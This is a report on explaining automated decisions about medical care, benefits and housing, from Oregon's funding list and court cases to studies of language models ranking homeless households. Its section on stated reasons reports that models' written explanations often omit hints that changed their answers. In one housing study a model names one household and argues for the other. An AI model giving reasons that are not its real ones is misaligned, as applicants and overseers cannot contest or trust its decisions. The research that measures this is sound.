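A guaranteed local place should make the process far more predictable. It will probably do less for diversity, because schools that take their pupils from nearby tend to be as segregated as their neighbourhoods. The district also promises to invest in all its schools, starting in the most underserved areas. This investment is closer to what the council of African American parents had asked for, but it depends on the budget, which an assignment rule can't control.

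### How the cases compare with Oregon

| | Oregon | Lungs | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people see concrete results before adoption? | Yes. The Commission published its first list in 1990 and withdrew it | Yes in 2021, through an online tool. The 2026 change took effect before public comment | Only in the week of the vote | Families learned their own result each year. The citywide pattern emerged over time |
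| Who bore the losses? | Poor patients with conditions below the funding line | Type O patients from 2023, and distant patients as well from 2026 | Families of young children, had the plan gone ahead | Families who could not research schools or travel to them |
| How did officials correct errors? | New ranking methods, hand adjustments and exceptions for patients | A new blood-type scale and exceptions for patients | They withdrew the whole schedule | They voted for two successive replacements, neither yet in use |
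| Who could stop it? | Federal officials and the state legislature | The network's board, under federal supervision | The superintendent and the School Committee | The school board |

Oregon and the three later cases are too few to show what makes such systems succeed, especially since people tend to write about the ones that cause trouble. But the lung score alone disproves the idea that good testing in advance is enough. Its designers had simulations and a public tool, and it still failed type O patients. The network protected those patients to some extent because it kept counting transplants by blood type after the launch and could change the scale without rebuilding the score.

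The speed of a correction also doesn't show how serious the harm was. Boston dropped its plan for new school hours in about two weeks, while patients who stood to lose their chance of a lung had not reversed the 2026 weights after more than six months. Nearly 350 people had commented before the July deadline, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*. Boston's parents lived in one city, knew what they stood to lose and could crowd into a meeting. Lung patients are ill and scattered, and someone who misses an offer because of a few points may never find out. Poor Oregonians with conditions below the line were in a similar position. Timing may also explain the difference, since it's easier to cancel a schedule that hasn't started than a score already in use.

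In all four cases, the people consulted could not stop the system themselves, and the officials who could were not always on their side. Federal lawyers used their power over Oregon to stop a list that discounted disabled people's lives. Federal officials also pressed for a change to the lung score that the lung network's own expert committee did not want. The network's board could change the score's weights itself, and did so in a single vote, whereas Oregon's legislators could not reorder the list.

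Stopping a system also leaves some people worse off than a good replacement would. When Boston cancelled its schedule, black children went back to being three times as likely as white children to start before 8 a.m., and Chang said the old start times still contained "institutional inequities". Families in San Francisco still use a lottery that the board rejected in 2018, because nothing has replaced it yet.

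## Can an automated system apply such rules and give its real reasons?

Oregon's claims software does little more than look up codes on a published list, so it is usually easy to say why it refused a treatment. Language models can deal with facts that the codes leave out, but the reasons for their decisions are much harder to find out.

### One request through Oregon's system

Suppose a surgeon requests approval to relieve pressure on the spinal nerves of a woman with back pain. The request includes a diagnosis code and a procedure code. The software finds both on line 343, which is funded, so the codes alone would get the operation approved. But the codes don't show whether she meets the clinical criteria in guideline note 37, so someone has to compare her records with the note. If that reviewer refuses the request, she gets a denial notice and can appeal with new evidence, such as a scan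 the reviewer had not seen.

The woman with the eye inflammation on line 471 gets a different kind of refusal. Unless an exception might apply, nobody needs to study her records, because her condition falls below the last funded line, 470. The Oregon Health Authority refuses some medically necessary services "for funding reasons", so the real reason may be that the treatment would help her but the state has chosen not to pay for it. She can check that reason against the list, and she can win an appeal if her doctor used the wrong code or if an exception covers her.

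In a 2001 case, the Oregon Court of Appeals upheld the state's refusal to pay for a patient's combined lung and liver transplant under the Oregon Health Plan, according to the law firm Horty Springer's *Stroeder v. Office of Med. Assistance Programs*. The court accepted the state's finding that no successful lung-liver transplant had been reported in the United States. It also rejected an ADA claim, because the state did not provide the operation to people without disabilities either. The patient could contest the state's actual reason, but the court would not consider his argument that the refusal broke federal Medicaid law, because he had not raised it with the agency first. That rule is hard on anyone who appeals without a lawyer.

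Many disputes are probably about paperwork. In 2025 the advisory group on the list's future voted unanimously to ask the state to consider letting health plans reopen a refused request when the doctor sends new documents, without delaying the patient's own appeal. The group's recommendations, published by the Oregon Health Authority, also call for reviewers to consult the Commission's policy first, then the state's specific rules, and only then clinical judgment or outside evidence.

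From January 2027, a denial notice can no longer give the funding line as the reason. It will have to explain why the treatment isn't medically necessary or why it falls outside the state plan's benefits. Medical necessity depends partly on the patient, so patients will have more to dispute, but fewer cases can be decided from a table of codes.

### Cuts that Idaho and Arkansas did not explain

Idaho also used a fixed formula, but the people affected could not see how it worked. The state gives people with developmental disabilities an annual budget for support at home, and their services cannot cost more than the budget unless they win an appeal. In July 2011 the state changed the variables, weights and constant in the budget formula, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage. Many budgets fell, and the notices gave only the new amount.

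Suppose, with invented numbers, that the formula was $10,000 plus $2,000 for each hour of help a person needs per day. Someone who needs eight hours gets a budget of $26,000. If the state lowers the hourly figure to $1,500, the budget falls to $22,000. It also falls to $22,000 if the state leaves the formula alone but an assessor writes down six hours instead of eight. The person should challenge the policy if the formula changed and ask for a correction if the assessor made a mistake, but they can't tell which happened from a notice that gives only the total.

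Participants sued, and a federal judge stopped the cuts. The state appealed, arguing that a lower budget calculation did not trigger the right to a hearing under Medicaid law or deprive anyone of property, as Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed and upheld the order against cutting budgets without adequate notice (*K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015). In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, the court held that an agency must give its reason "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense".

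Idaho had meanwhile drafted a new notice, but the federal district court in Idaho rejected that too because it still did not explain the reductions. Four years into the case, the court held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", according to *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* by the ACLU, a civil liberties group that represented the participants. The ACLU valued the restored care at about $30 million a year.

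In Arkansas, nurses used their discretion to decide how many hours of home care elderly and disabled people received until 1 January 2016, when the state gave that job to an algorithm. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the plaintiffs alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent (Justia).

In 2016 a federal judge ruled that Arkansas had not adequately told recipients about the change in how it set their hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). In May 2018 a state judge ruled that the state had not given the public proper notice of the rule before adopting it, and he banned the algorithm until the state adopted the rule correctly. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the algorithm set hours for about 8,000 people.

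The state then issued an emergency rule, and the judge held the state in contempt. The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in 2019, according to Justia. By then the state had also adopted a new rule through the proper procedure and the lower court had lifted its ban, so the Supreme Court dismissed the state's remaining appeal as moot, according to a separate Justia summary.

These Arkansas rulings required the state to announce its method for setting care hours and to tell people about the change. They did not forbid the state to use a formula, nor did they decide how many hours anyone needed. Oregon had done much of what the rulings required by publishing its list, and a state that published a harsh formula might well satisfy the courts.

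### Ranking people for housing

A language model could in principle read a whole case file, including facts that no formula anticipated. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Street-Level AI* with real records from homelessness services in St. Louis. They had two small models compare pairs of households and choose which should get transitional housing, the longer and more expensive kind of help. They sampled about 40 percent of all possible pairs, combined the choices into a ranking, and repeated the procedure.

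The two rankings from the same model had little in common, with correlations ranging from 0.03, or almost no relation, to 0.48. Correlations with the city's official vulnerability scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.22. The researchers also checked whether the rankings predicted who had received intensive help. For a random pair of single adults, one who got such help and one who didn't, the official score ranked the recipient higher 69 percent of the time. The Llama model did so 62 percent of the time and the DeepSeek model 51 or 52 percent, where guessing would give 50. For families and young people, neither the scores nor the models did much better than guessing. Caseworkers' decisions also depend on what housing is free that week, so no ranking could predict them very well.

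A year later, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues ranked the same groups of households again in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026). One of their models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, was also used in the earlier study.

| Group | Households | Agreement between runs, 2025 (Spearman) | Agreement between runs, 2026 (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
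| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The studies used different measures of correlation, but Kendall's usually gives the lower figure for the same two rankings, so the improvement is real. The 2025 prompt instructed the model to decide which household to prioritise but gave no criteria. The 2026 prompt defined the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need homelessness services again within two years, even after getting help. It also required a short reason, which the researchers found made the choices steadier. They did not test the definition separately, but it probably helped a good deal. Without a definition, a model has to choose between helping those at greatest risk and helping those likely to do best, and its choice may vary from pair to pair.

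Even with a correlation of 0.88, the two rankings of families disagree on 6 percent of pairs, or some 14,600. The models also made circular choices within a single run, putting A before B, B before C, and C before A. The least consistent model did so in about 5 percent of all sets of three, compared with 25 percent for coin tosses. When choices are circular, a family's place depends on how the software breaks the circle, which has nothing to do with the family's need.

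These models were small and are now old. The 2025 team used them for the ranking because confidential records could not leave its own computers, and a public agency might face the same restriction. A model that disagrees with the official score is also not necessarily wrong. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), officials and researchers in Los Angeles found that white clients tended to score higher than others on the same questionnaire, which gives people 0 to 17 points there, and that the score did not measure vulnerability accurately.

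### Whose values does the model apply?

Consistency does not help if the model applies values that nobody chose. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models a choice between two kidney patients, one of whom had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs. Each model could pick either patient or leave the choice to chance. Seven of the models were run both with and without extended reasoning, which made 19 versions in all.

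In an earlier study with the same cases, 67.6 percent of people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit. The reasoning versions of the models did so 9.4 percent of the time and the other versions 24.7 percent, and most versions nearly always chose at random. On a related set of cases, the models held patients responsible for their behaviour almost exactly as much as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale compared with 4.42, so the disagreement was over whether that responsibility should affect who gets a kidney.

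The models weren't obviously wrong. Their choices were closer to the position of the federal lawyers who objected when Oregon refused liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis than to the public's. But one model, Llama 4 Scout, chose the patient without the habit almost every time and never left the choice to chance. An agency that replaced one model with another could reverse its policy on drinkers without anyone voting on the change or noticing it.

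The wording of a request can have a similar effect. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that models favoured the patient's autonomy when the prompt presented a decision as the patient's own. They favoured the patient's welfare when a clinician was deciding, and fairness to everyone when a committee was.

Training language models on people's choices makes their decisions more like the public's. *Who Gets the Kidney?* trained models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested how well the models predicted ten more decisions from each person. The best model improved from 58 percent correct to 77 percent. But a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow, scored 78 percent after learning from the same data. For these patients, who were described by three facts, the language model was harder to inspect and no more accurate.

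### Right once and right every time

Current models are far more capable than those in the housing studies, but they still have lapses. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on 136 sets of four closely related questions, all meant to be easy for people. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the answers to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a set right on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

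| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right only about 70 percent of the time (0.978 to the 16th power). It does much better because it tends to fail the same few questions repeatedly. When one of the twelve best models made a mistake in a set, it usually missed just one of the four questions. In a benefits office, running a request twice would therefore rarely reveal a mistake, since the same applicant would usually be turned down both times, while someone with a nearly identical case might be approved.

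The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so these figures shouldn't be read as error rates for medical claims. On text alone, the nine best models got entire sets right 83 to 97 percent of the time. People who tried the original question in each set were right 90.8 percent of the time.

In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model missed a detail the researchers had changed and either answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. A model might make a similar mistake with Oregon's coverage rules, which have long differed from those of other states, by applying the usual rule instead. Ordinary software that looks up codes can't make that mistake, and it always gives the same answer for the same codes.

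### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

A language model can write a clear explanation for any decision, but it reaches the decision through internal calculations that are not in words, and the explanation need not match them. Suppose a model gives a flat to one family and cites a child's asthma. It may have chosen that family because that family was listed first, and then written the kind of reason that people usually give.

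Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out conditions for a model's account of its reasons to be faithful. The stated reasons must affect the answer, the answer must come from them, and the account must include every important influence on the answer. They add that the reasoning should be sound, though they accept that a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

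Researchers often test whether a model gives its real reasons by slipping a hint into a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. In a 2025 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported using such hints about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Both models are now old, and Barez and colleagues note that other researchers have warned that such tests can overstate the problem.

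Faithfulness also varies widely between models. A study cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that it ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across 12 models and depended more on how developers had trained them than on their size. Another study it cites found that rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without making them less accurate, so a test of accuracy alone would miss the decline. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, as in a long calculation. A model probably doesn't need written reasoning to choose between two families, since it can do that in a single step and write the reasons afterwards.

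In the 2026 housing study, a model occasionally named one household as its decision and then gave reasons for choosing the other. The researchers used a second model to work out which household the answer selected. An applicant who received such an answer in a letter would not know what to appeal against.

An agency can test a stated reason without looking inside the model. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor cited as decisive and checking whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. In the example of the flat, the agency would delete the asthma from the file and run the case again. If the family still came first, the asthma was probably not the deciding reason, although it might have been one of several reasons that were each enough on their own.

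This test won't find a factor the model never mentioned. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) offers a method for finding details that influence a model's decisions on job, loan and university applications but rarely appear in its reasoning. Because the method works on many cases, it can show that a system is biased but not whether the bias affected a particular applicant.

### A model that decides, or a rule that it applies

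Suppose a state wants a language model to handle the request for back surgery. It could give the model the patient's records and the guideline note, and ask for a decision with reasons. Or it could have the model answer a separate question about each criterion in the note and quote the passage in the records it relied on. An ordinary program would then combine the answers according to the published rule.

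If the model makes the whole decision, it can take account of something the people who wrote the note never thought of, as the Arkansas nurses could before 2016. But the agency can't be sure that the reasons in the letter are the ones that led to the decision, or which values the model used where its instructions had gaps.

If a program applies the rule, it can print in the denial notice its record of which criterion the patient failed and on what evidence. The patient can then reply that the reviewer overlooked a scan, or that the cited passage is about her other leg. The program's explanation is accurate about the rule because the program actually ran that rule. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a similar existing method, in which a model translates a question into computer code and the code then produces the answer.

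The model still has to make some judgments. Whether a symptom is severe enough to meet a criterion can be a close call, and the model's stated reason for that finding may be as unreliable as any other. But the doubt is now limited to one finding, which a doctor can check against the records. If the model also rewrites the notice in plain language, it may introduce mistakes, so the patient should get the program's record as well.

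A fixed rule may still be bad. Idaho's formula was fixed too, and the Los Angeles questionnaire favoured white clients. A fixed rule helps people who are turned down under it only if the agency publishes it, explains how it applied to them, and allows exceptions. Oregon's advisory group allowed for exceptions by putting clinical judgment last in its order of decision and asking the state to allow individual medical review.

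For refusing care, a published rule that a model helps to apply is a better design than a model that decides by itself. Letting the model decide is easier to defend where no workable rule exists and a mistake is easy to reverse, but few refusals of medical care or housing meet both conditions.

### Does human review solve the problem?

Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring a person to make the final decision. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician to deny health plan coverage for care as medically unnecessary. The law also requires software used in these reviews to consider the patient's own medical history, not only data about groups. Arizona and Maryland passed laws on the use of AI in such refusals later that year.

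Medicare adopted a similar safeguard for WISeR, a six-year trial that began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and nerve-stimulator implants, before Medicare pays. Under the design announced in 2025, a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request. The companies earn a share of the money their reviews save, so they have a financial incentive to refuse requests regardless of the patient's needs.

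A clinician can catch an absurd refusal and can be held responsible for it, but seeing a computer's prediction may change people's minds. In an experiment reported by Pokharel and colleagues in 2025, 458 online workers chose which homeless households should get more intensive help. Some of the workers saw a computer's estimate of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, and this pushed undecided participants towards households with a lower risk. Doctors may be harder to sway than online workers. Still, a reviewer who reads the records before the software's recommendation is more likely to form an independent view, and the requirement for a clinician's decision does not guarantee that the clinician will read the records first.
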